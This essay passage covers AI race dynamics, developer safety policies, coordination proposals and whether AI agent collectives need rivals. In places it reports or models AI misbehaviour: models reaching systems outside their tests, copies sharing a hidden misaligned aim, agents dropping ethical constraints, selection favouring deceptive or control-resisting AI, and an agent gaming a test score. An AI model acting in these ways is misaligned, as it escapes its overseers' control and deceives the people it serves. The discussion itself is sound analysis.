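All these models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how 338 participants recruited online behaved in a simple race.

Participants played in pairs, each in the role of a company developing a technology. In every round, they chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and earned them more. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

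A player who made unsafe choices and then won or tied risked a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen the unsafe option. For a player who chose it in every round, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, before they added the 10% group, and both failed. Players in the 90% group did not choose the unsafe option significantly less often than those in the 60% group. Players' general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

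The rules may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a typical game of nine rounds, a player who makes one unsafe choice against an opponent who is always safe finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, that choice carries only a 10% risk of a setback. The player can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 if both are safe throughout. So a single unsafe choice greatly raised the expected score in every group, even though always choosing the unsafe option was very risky in two of them.

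When the researchers looked for other patterns in the data, they found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so. In one version of the analysis, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8 for a player who was level and had just played safe. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead, but this pattern is less reliable. After rounds in which both players had played safe, it was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

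Fernández Domingos and Han interpret the results as a sign that players fear falling behind. But copying an unsafe opponent can also be a sensible strategy, since a player who stays half a step behind will lose the entire prize. The pattern also doesn't prove that one player's choice caused the other's, because each choice depends on everything that has happened in the game so far. The researchers warn against reading their results as causal.

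The experiment also doesn't test the models' main claims. Every player had a rival, so it can't show whether people would have been more careful without one. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the models of catastrophe assume that one developer's risks fall on all the others. Testing these claims would require a race in which one player's setback can ruin both, and a comparison group that plays for the same money against a fixed benchmark, as some of Jordan and colleagues' participants did.

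## How AI developers have behaved under rivalry, and the alternatives proposed

The players in that experiment could only choose a speed, but real developers can also publish their methods, recruit each other's staff and ask the government to restrain them all at once. On 30 November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI published essays calling for limits on their own industry, while their companies went on competing for customers and investors.

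### What rivalry may have improved

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, write that commercial competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Customers who dislike one company's model can switch to another's, but it is harder to show that rivalry has sped up progress or lowered prices. Schmitz could compare the Minnesota mines before and after Brazilian ore reached Chicago, whereas AI companies have had rivals for most of the time they have sold models. Better chips and algorithms would also have made AI cheaper for a monopolist to run, although a monopolist might have kept more of the saving.

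Anthropic argues that rivalry can spread safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, accepts that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but hopes to get companies to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) explains how this works in hiring. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which one. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He has sometimes seen customers and the media have a similar effect.

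This is one participant's account of his own strategy, and it doesn't name the practices or the companies. But two events in the autumn of 2026 fit it. In September, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Later that month, six companies signed an accord at the White House that calls for an independent auditor or evaluator at each of them. Anthropic's example may have helped. However, Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, points out that three of the signatories had just disclosed incidents in which their models reached computer systems outside their tests. Those incidents might have led to the same promise without any competition over safety.

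The other event began on 22 November, when OpenAI published a score it had used privately since at least 2019 to track its models' progress, and proposed basing a limit on it. Anthropic disagreed and published its own figures twelve days later to explain why. The companies' rivalry over who would define the limit gave outsiders information about both of them.

A race to the top probably works best for practices that recruits and customers can see. They can easily find out whether a company admits evaluators, but not whether the evaluators catch anything. Competition among English hospitals in the 1990s seems to have had a similar effect, improving the aspects of care that buyers could see and worsening those they couldn't.

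Amodei acknowledges that the strategy also has a drawback. It works better for a company in the lead, and such a company makes the whole field move faster. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks the first race doesn't justify the second, given that even the best current practices are badly inadequate. Because Amodei says the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is behind, Mowshowitz sees less need for Anthropic to lead. It is unclear how much the field would slow down if Anthropic didn't lead, since OpenAI and Google would still be competing with each other.

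### What it has cost

The most visible cost of the rivalry is money. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, planned capital spending of up to $205 billion for the year, and Meta up to $145 billion. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that OpenAI was trying to raise at least $30 billion from private investors.

These totals don't show how much of the spending is duplication. A second data centre isn't duplication if it handles customer requests that the first lacks the capacity for. But if two companies each train a model with much the same abilities, they have paid twice for what one model could have provided. The second model may still be useful as a check on the first, as Livermore's simulation programs are for Los Alamos.

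Secrecy makes companies repeat each other's work. OpenAI's private score measures how well a model predicts the company's own unpublished code, while Anthropic tests its models on different code, also its own. Each company had to learn separately how such a score relates to what a model can do, and neither can check its result against the other's. They have a good reason to hide the code, since a model trained on it would get an inflated score. But a trusted third party could keep one test secret from everyone and run it on every company's models.

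Rivalry can also weaken promises about safety. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company tracks and prepares for AI abilities that could cause severe harm, such as biological and chemical ones. When OpenAI revised it in April 2025, the company announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Any adjustment would require OpenAI to first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause allowing adjustments.

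The clause is less dangerous if only careful companies are involved. Suppose two companies follow it, and each has safeguards that score 10. Neither is allowed to relax its safeguards until the other releases something less safe, so both stay at 10. But if a third company that has made no such promise releases a system that scores 4, both are allowed to drop to 5, and the least careful developer sets the standard for everybody. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met that condition, and it would be deciding while losing customers to a less careful rival.

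A defender of the clause could reply that once one dangerous system is on sale, keeping a second off the market protects few people. The clause might also deter rivals, who would know that cutting corners would gain them only a brief advantage. This kind of threat makes restraint possible in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

A company can rewrite its own framework when a rival gets ahead, but the law now sets some requirements that it can't change. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document explaining how its practices meet the demands of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and a European code of practice.

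The New York Times reported in September that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The episode is only weak evidence that competition makes developers hasty, because managers without rivals also ignore warnings.

### When developers held back

That same month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters. The model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. A simple race model would not predict this decision. Altman and Brockman later wrote that OpenAI had also paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", as reported in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*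 (2026).

Altman also said that OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

These decisions are compatible with self-interest. A model that deceives its users or exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and Tsoy's model suggests that competing firms have good reason to prevent accidents they would have to pay for. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay was also short. The episode shows that a developer under heavy competitive pressure will hold back a model it considers faulty, but not that it would hold back one that worked well and was dangerous mainly to other people.

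Anthropic's restraint in November is a better test because, according to Amodei, no incident forced it. The company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that the six-week delay in pretraining will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, explains that the company's other research continues during the delay. When pretraining starts, it can presumably use whatever the researchers have learned by then. Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the postponement.

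The 14-day wait matters more because it applies to every new model, and each model would otherwise help build the next one sooner. If Anthropic kept to it while AI was taking over AI research, the wait would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

By Gan's figures, a developer that falls two or three days behind loses about 0.2% of what it expects to earn, and accepting such a small loss is little evidence of whether a company would accept a large one. Investors don't seem to have minded, either. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the news, according to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Investors may have thought that caution would protect the company from an expensive accident, or that a law of the kind Amodei wants would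 protect it from competitors.

### What each proposal would coordinate

Governments, companies and forecasters have proposed several alternatives to leaving each developer to decide for itself.

| Proposal | What developers would have in common | Limit on speed | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Internal controls and outside audits | None | The companies themselves |
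| Amodei's proposed law | Risk assessments, testing, evaluators, a wait before new models help build better ones | Yes | The US government |
| OpenAI's agreed limits | A ceiling on capability that rises as safeguards improve | Yes | Nobody named |
| A deal with China | The pace of AI research in both countries | Yes | The two governments |
| A single Western project | All frontier development in the West | Only if the project's leaders choose one | Whoever runs the project |

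The heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It asks each company for four layers of protection. Internal controls should monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and a separate internal team should check that those controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator should also check the controls, and an independent board committee should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

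The accord has no penalties. President Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. It also sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it to do little to slow the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, being able to see each other's unreleased models helps rivals sustain restraint, but the accord may not make this possible because it doesn't require companies to publish the audits. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

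His own proposal would turn much of it into law. Companies would have to assess risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using one internally, and they would have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or government-licensed private testers would examine the models, and every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators. The government could block a model's release, and even its training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

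The law would also make companies wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Lifland estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Because the wait would bind all American developers, none of them would lose ground to another by observing it. Anthropic's voluntary wait does not bind its rivals, which may be why it is only 14 days.

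Lifland supports most of this but doubts that the government can judge well enough which models to block. The science of risk assessment is immature, so officials will have to make disputed judgments even if the law describes the procedure carefully. The AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge whether a model is safe, but a cap would also restrict harmless research.

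Altman and Brockman want developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to prove that their safeguards work before passing each limit. They write that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They argue that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it was far beyond their understanding.

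Such an agreement needs a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of a text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. On OpenAI's test, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1 between an early chatbot and a system that can do original mathematics.

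Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that each company measures the loss on its own code, so one company's 0.76 may not mean the same as another's. He also showed that the loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The difference comes from later stages of training, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. If an agreement limited only the loss, companies would work harder on those later stages, which Kaplan thinks might be more dangerous.

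### One project or several

Merging all the developers would end the race between them without anyone having to measure it. According to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, Altman told OpenAI's employees about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. In one, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips its rivals use to train and run their models. A government could get a similar result more peacefully by bringing the companies into a national project, or several governments could share an international one.

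In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research organisation Forethought compared having a single Western project with having several. A single project would stop Western companies from racing each other, but it might alarm China and intensify the race between China and the West. It could spend more on protecting its secrets, but it would also be a more attractive target for spies. Forethought tentatively opposed merging the projects, mainly because whoever controlled the single project would have so much power.

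A single project might also wrongly dismiss a good method, as the Manhattan Project's leaders did with thermal diffusion, and have no outside team to make up for the mistake. It could reduce this risk by running two laboratories that check each other's work, like Los Alamos and Livermore. But both would still depend on the same leaders' beliefs about what is dangerous, and neither could correct its funders.

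### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law doesn't stop a company from slowing down on its own, so Anthropic didn't need anyone's permission to delay its training. An agreement between competitors to slow down is legally riskier. Courts treat agreements to fix prices or limit output as illegal without considering whether they did any good. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

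Research partnerships and standard-setting have some protection from antitrust law. Gan notes that under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, the Department of Justice applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures and standards work. Safety standards such as those in the White House Accord should be easier to defend than an agreement on development speed. But a law firm that Gan cites has warned that the accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since the six large companies could also discuss other matters there.

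Developers who agreed to slow down would want to argue that unrestrained competition is dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An association of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price because it feared that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that the rule of reason doesn't allow the defence that competition itself is unreasonable, and that only Congress could decide whether it is. Developers might still persuade a court that a particular standard improves their products, but that argument would be better for defending an audit than a promise to make no progress for a year.

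Companies can, however, legally lobby together for a law and then obey it together, which gives Amodei's proposal a legal advantage over OpenAI's. A private agreement on limits would probably need an exemption from Congress or close government supervision, and therefore almost as much government involvement as a statute.

Judges have good reasons to be suspicious. In Gan's model, a common limit on research would move computing power from research to serving customers, so people would get more use of today's models but wait longer for better ones. Gan doesn't show that customers would gain overall. The Chinese polysilicon producers who promised not to sell below a benchmark price also said they were ending harmful competition.

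### Protecting the leaders

Critics think companies ask for regulation because it will protect them. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry exploits the rules meant to control it. Fudenberg and Koh cite similar warnings from the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz.

They have a serious case. Audits, board committees and embedded evaluators cost about as much for a small company as for a large one, so they take a larger share of a small company's budget. The largest companies also know the most about the technology, so officials will rely on their advice about where to set the limits. Teller's campaign for the Livermore laboratory succeeded without the money that a $1.4 trillion company could put behind a similar campaign today. Once a rule is in place, it is also hard to tell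 which companies would have entered the industry without it.

But a limit on capability affects competition differently from a licence. If the leaders may not go beyond a certain capability, companies behind them can catch up, and the leaders will then have to compete with more firms on price and service. A company that only wanted to protect its position would prefer expensive paperwork to a limit on its best models. The critics' case is therefore stronger against licences and audits than against capability limits. A law could reduce the problem by applying only to the most capable models. Amodei also makes two proposals that someone seeking protection from competitors would have no obvious reason to make. He wants companies to remain fully liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with every rule, and he wants states to be free to pass stricter laws.

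### Rivals abroad

An American law binds only companies under American jurisdiction. If Chinese developers keep going at full speed, a slowdown that outlasts the American lead would only change who builds the dangerous system first. For this reason, Amodei opposes a general pause, because he thinks authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI. He proposes keeping advanced chips out of China to lengthen the lead, and using some of the extra time for safety.

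Lifland accepts that argument but thinks the American lead is far shorter than the many years needed to reduce the risk to a very low level. So the AI Futures Project would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown that covers both countries. If the talks failed, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

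The two plans depend on different guesses about how difficult safety is. If a year or two of extra work would make superintelligent AI safe, a domestic law and export controls might be enough. If it will take ten years, they won't be, and the choice is between a deal with China and a large risk. A pause might also fail to impress China, which could use the time to catch up. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but it doesn't limit how much research each side may do.

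### How much control it would take

Every proposal to limit rivalry gives somebody power over the rivals. A US agency that could block AI training would have a lot of influence over a few very rich companies, and a government might use that influence to punish companies it disliked. Amodei therefore wants a well-defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Stopping competition everywhere and permanently would take much more control than such an agency would have.

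In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition leads the world somewhere almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers usually won when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, though no one had decided that they should. Competition that people set up for a purpose, such as an election or a market with rules, doesn't count as evolutionary.

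Assadi thinks three things could prevent such a future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but make life worse. Strong coordination between states could do the same. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its competitors and live as it liked. If none of these happens, he finds it hard to see what would stop competition from deciding the outcome.

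For example, if you give a world government a 30% chance, strong coordination a 40% chance without one, and defensive advantage a 30% chance if both fail, the chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 29%. Assadi argues that you need to be very confident about at least one of the three to dismiss the danger, though he doesn't defend any particular figures.

Competition doesn't always determine what countries do, even now. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which Assadi thinks makes them poorer and less healthy, but their rivals haven't forced them to stop. He suspects that this freedom depends on unusual wealth and rapid change, and may not last. He also thinks advanced AI could make permanent control possible for the first time, since AI systems that enforce rules need not age, die or change their goals. Assadi warns that attempts to stop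 competition could create other serious risks, because a bad ruler could use such systems just as well as a good one.

In his 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two problems that he thinks Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* treats as one. In the first, competition leaves all the competitors worse off than they could have been, as in an arms race. Coordination can solve this, at least in principle, because everybody would prefer the result. In the second, some competitors have an advantage because of what they want. Carlsmith imagines "locusts" that care only about spreading through space and burning up resources as fast as possible. Nobody can offer them a better deal, because they want the waste itself. Others would have to restrain them by force, and that power could itself become oppressive.

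One reader replied that there was perhaps an 80% chance that defence would be easier than attack in space. On that view, leaving the locusts alone might lose only about a fifth of the future's potential value. This is a guess about technology nobody has built, but it illustrates why Assadi's third condition matters. If communities can defend themselves easily, they need much less control over their neighbours.

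AI developers mostly seem to have the kind of problem that coordination can solve. Leaders of several competing companies have said they would like everyone to slow down, so a rule that binds them all would give them something they want. A developer that thinks the danger is imaginary would expect to lose by agreeing to slow down, so somebody would have to compel it.

How much compulsion a limit requires also depends on how many groups could break it. Only a few companies can now afford to train a frontier model, and they need enormous numbers of chips, which inspectors can find. If better algorithms let smaller groups train equally capable models, inspectors would have to cover hundreds of companies instead of a handful. A temporary limit avoids most of this added enforcement, provided that safety research makes enough progress before inspections would have to become that widespread.

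## Whether a collective of AI agents would need rivals

A company that runs ten thousand AI agents can put them all under one coordinating agent or split them into competing teams. Human groups seem to benefit from rivals partly because people have private aims and can hide how hard they work, and partly because nobody knows beforehand what will succeed. AI agents may have only some of these problems.

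### Workers who want the same thing

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Wei Dai (2019) asked what stops companies from growing when so many industries reward size. A large firm can spread its fixed costs over more sales, and monopolies that merge can stop overcharging each other. Suppose a town's only miller sells flour to its only baker, neither has other costs, and people buy 100 loaves minus one for every penny of the price. The miller does best by charging 50p for the flour in a loaf, and the baker then charges 75p and sells 25 loaves. Together they earn £18.75. If they merge, the most profitable price for a loaf is 50p, and they sell 50 loaves and earn £25, so the owners and the customers gain.

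Firms do not keep merging until only one is left, because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of people. Dai attributes much of this cost to people having different aims. Managers hide bad results, departments fight over budgets, and firms pay people to check other people's work.

If every worker were an AGI that tried to do what the chief executive wanted, nearly all these costs would disappear. A human buyer has a reason to understate how much a product is worth to him, but copies of one AGI could ask each other and expect an honest answer. Considering only efficiency, Dai saw no reason copies of a single AGI should not run the whole economy.

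That conclusion depends on how the remaining costs grow with the firm's size. Suppose each worker adds 10 to a firm's output and coordinating n workers costs 0.01n². The firm does best with 500 workers. If nine-tenths of the coordination cost comes from differing aims and copies eliminate that part, the best size rises to 5,000 but is still limited.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah, who discussed the essay with Dai online, agreed that shared aims would remove principal–agent costs but thought other difficulties would remain. Copies that know different things need time and computing power to share that information. Shah did not remember having different aims from the large companies he had worked in, but he found that a company's plan, if it had one, was too large and complex to understand easily.

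Dai answered with Robin Hanson's idea that each division could run like a separate company, with the head office stepping in only when coordination would be worthwhile. Shah replied that such divisions would no longer compete with other firms, so the owner would learn less from seeing which firms succeed at a division's job. Dai pointed out that the owner could still keep separate accounts for each division and close any that lost money. Shah called this a good point, but had assumed that each division would be the only one of its kind, so the owner would have nothing to replace it with.

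Separate accounts are also less informative without outside firms. If one division makes all the flour, its profit depends mostly on the price the head office lets it charge. Shah guessed that the loss from having no other firms to compare with would be small, and came to agree that differing aims were the larger problem. Neither Shah nor Dai had measurements. Dai stayed somewhat uncertain because Hanson had said that groups can coordinate badly even when their values match perfectly. Dai had asked Hanson why, but Hanson had not answered.

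*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* also predicts that some countries may put all their industry under one AGI and outcompete those that refuse. Shah doubted this because a country with a less efficient economy does not usually disappear, so selection between countries is weak unless they go to war. Dai recalled that many people in the West had favoured central planning when the Soviet economy seemed likely to overtake theirs, and admitted that the example was also a warning about using theory to predict the future.

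### Sharing what they learn

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, think AI will favour central control even while people still do much of the work. They compare a chain whose head office owns the cafés with one whose local managers own them. A manager who owns her café has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because she could still profit from that knowledge if she fell out with the head office. But central ownership makes it easier to coordinate decisions that affect several cafés.

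AI can shift the balance towards the head office in two ways. It can turn what only the manager knew into records that the head office can own, and it can help the head office process more of them. Once the knowledge can move, central ownership is better in their model whenever

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Here N is the number of cafés and K is the number the head office can keep track of. Joint direction multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by λ, and α is the fraction of that effort's ordinary value that she could get without the head office. With 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, a λ of about 12 is enough for central ownership to be better if the head office can keep track of only ten cafés, and about 1.2 is enough if it can keep track of all 100. These thresholds are sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership may also be better below them.

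Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms on average, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They find early signs of all three. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at its head office to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The four largest firms' share of American retail sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. But these trends began long before modern AI and may have other causes.

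In this model, local ownership helps only by giving managers a reason to work hard. If AI agents worked equally hard whoever owned the café, local ownership would lose that advantage, and the case for central control would be even stronger. But the model has no competing chain, so it can't show whether one company should own every café in the country.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also consider an economy run entirely by AI. Some decisions would still have to be made locally, because a rover on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth, and no one can write rules in advance for every situation. These are good reasons for a head office to delegate, but it can delegate to its own agents without having rivals.

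The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel goes further in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). He imagines Google run by copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies replace 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the company's code and answer every customer. A central AI absorbs what they have learned and sends out new, specialised copies. Google could also copy a whole team that had worked well together and give each copy a different project. Patel is only 25% sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work.

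Patel expects these firms to be much larger than today's, but he doesn't think one of them must take over the economy. He accepts Gwern's argument that a firm's internal plans need an outside test such as profit and loss. He also expects one principal–agent problem to get worse, because the AI in charge would know everything about the firm while its shareholders would know as little as they do now. They would have good reason to want a rival firm, because they could at least compare the two firms' results.

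*Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* presents markets as a workaround for human limits. People need prices and contracts because they can't see into each other's minds or copy each other's skills. The essay raises the question of why AI systems that can do both would stay separate enough to trade. Readers replied that each copy of an AI can hold only so much information at once, that copies may no longer exchange skills easily once they have learned different things, and that a copy would still have to check whether what it received was safe to use.

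The essay's author answered that a summary is usually enough, since people become competent at most jobs within three years. One reader thought important new knowledge would always grow at least as fast as a single system's capacity to learn it. If so, even a perfectly united collective will consist of specialists who don't fully understand each other, much like the employees of the companies where Shah worked.

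### Mistakes that every copy makes

If three reviewers each miss a tenth of the serious errors in a piece of work, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only one error in a thousand. Three copies of one reviewer that react identically to the same work will still miss a tenth.

Real copies fall in between. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports that copies of one language model fail together far more often than they would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors overlap more between accurate models, and between models from the same developer. More capable copies may therefore make fewer mistakes but be worse at catching the ones they still make.

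A rival helps only if it makes different mistakes. But models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, according to research cited in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). Two collectives trained on much the same text could compete for years without discovering a false belief they shared. Similarly, the Minnesota mines competed with each other before 1980 but all worked under the same wasteful rules.

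An owner can get a different point of view without setting up a competition, for instance by having people or a differently built system check the work. But the owner has to suspect that the checks are needed and be willing to act on the results.

The same difficulty applies to aims. Dai assumes that the AGI wants what its owner wants. If training gives it a slightly different aim, every copy will have that aim, and none will have a reason to report the others. In a human company, a clerk who disapproves of a fraud can go to the police. Bostrom noticed before Dai that an AI system could pursue secret plans more easily because it would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to bribe or poach, but this helps the system's owner only if the plans are the owner's.

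Good aims in each agent may not be enough, either. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents with narrow tasks sometimes dropped ethical constraints that a single agent with the whole task kept in mind.

### Ideas nobody has tried

The AI company Thinking Machines cited Hayek in July 2026 to explain why a central intelligence would struggle to run an economy. The company described productive knowledge as "tacit, local, fleeting" and privately held, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted on the blog Cafe Hayek (DBx, 2026). Brynjolfsson and Hitzig answer part of this argument, because AI can record much of what a local manager knows. But AI can't record whether people will buy bread at five in the morning if no baker has ever opened at that hour.

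The Montreal Economic Institute, a think tank, makes the same point about prices, arguing that the knowledge in a price does not exist until people trade. Simulations have not resolved the issue. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) compares several ways of planning an economy but acknowledges that its experiment leaves out the discovery of new goods.

A collective of AI copies could run some experiments better than rival firms do. When one bakery opens early and outsells another, the reason may be its opening time or the baker's ability. An owner with two copies of the same AI manager can have one open early and the other late, in similar shops, and rule out differences in the managers' ability. The owner can make this comparison without a rival, as long as customers are free to stay away.

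Copies would be worse at deciding which ideas deserve a trial. Suppose an inventor needs one backer, and each of 20 investors has a 10% chance of liking the idea. If the investors judge independently, the chance that at least one likes it is about 88%. If they are copies that always agree, the chance is 10%. The collective could set aside money for ideas it considers foolish, but it would still decide how much to set aside and when to stop funding them.

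### Selection among things that can be copied

Evolution requires things that vary, survive at different rates and reproduce. Gwern argues that companies meet only the first two conditions. A successful company can start a new one, but it can't easily pass on whatever made it successful, because a company consists of people and their habits. Gwern thinks this is why offshoots of the best companies don't take over every industry, and why the Medici bank's troubles five centuries ago were so similar to those of banks today.

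Animal breeders estimate how much selection will improve the next generation by multiplying the chosen parents' advantage over the average by the fraction of that advantage their offspring inherit. Suppose the best companies are 20% more productive than the average, and new companies modelled on them keep a twentieth of that lead. If the new companies replaced all the old ones, average productivity would rise by 1%. If the companies were AI collectives that their owners could copy exactly, it would rise by 20%.

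After that, however, all the collectives would be identical, so selection would have no effect until someone changed some of them. Exact copying therefore makes selection much more powerful but also removes the variety that helps people notice shared mistakes.

Stronger selection helps only if it favours traits that people want. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that it probably will not. AI systems differ, people will keep and copy some more than others, and the copies will inherit their traits. He concluded that natural selection will apply to AI and favour selfishness, as it usually does in nature.

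In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI may meet these conditions but not that selfishness follows. They point out that dog breeding also meets these conditions, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people did not breed from dogs that bit them. Natural selection tends to produce selfishness because nobody chooses which animals reproduce. As long as people decide which AI systems to copy, the result depends on what those people want. This doesn't make the systems safe, since an army might want dangerous ones, just as some breeders wanted fighting dogs.

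Boudry and Friederich think commercial competition can work the same way. Airlines compete hard for passengers, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and governments regulate it. Security failures exposed after the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie helped bankrupt the airline. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI has many more uses than an aircraft and that even its designers understand it less well.

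The poultry company's violent hens are harder to square with this argument than aircraft are, because the company controlled their breeding but selected only for eggs. A company that keeps copying the AI agents with the best sales figures might similarly end up with agents that mislead customers or undermine other agents. Boudry and Friederich answer a related worry, that selfish AI systems might pretend to be docile, by noting that a system must be selfish before it can hide selfishness. But the hens did not need to hide their violence, because the company never looked at how they behaved in a group.

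*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models how carefully people would have to choose which AI systems to reward. In the model, aligned AI systems provide a service to people that reduces their own reproduction by c, and people reward AI systems with a benefit B. Selection favours full alignment if rB is at least c, where r measures how well people direct their rewards to aligned systems. If B is 10 and c is 4, r has to be at least 0.4. If people reward aligned and self-directed systems equally, r is 0 and selection never favours alignment. Biologists use a rule of the same form for cooperation between relatives, with relatedness in place of r. Relatedness also determined how well Biernaskie's crop plants cooperated.

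Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one danger. If AI systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing power, nobody would be choosing among them, and selection could well favour those best at resisting control. Competition between collectives is therefore much less dangerous when their owners control the copying.

### Whether markets would restrain a misaligned agent

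Markets might also influence AI agents by changing their incentives, without eliminating any of them. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) models an economy in which each firm gives an AI agent some computing capacity. The agent values both the firm's profit and a score that the owner doesn't value, such as one earned by passing a test without doing the job the test was meant to check. It diverts capacity to the score until another unit of capacity would be worth the same to it in either use.

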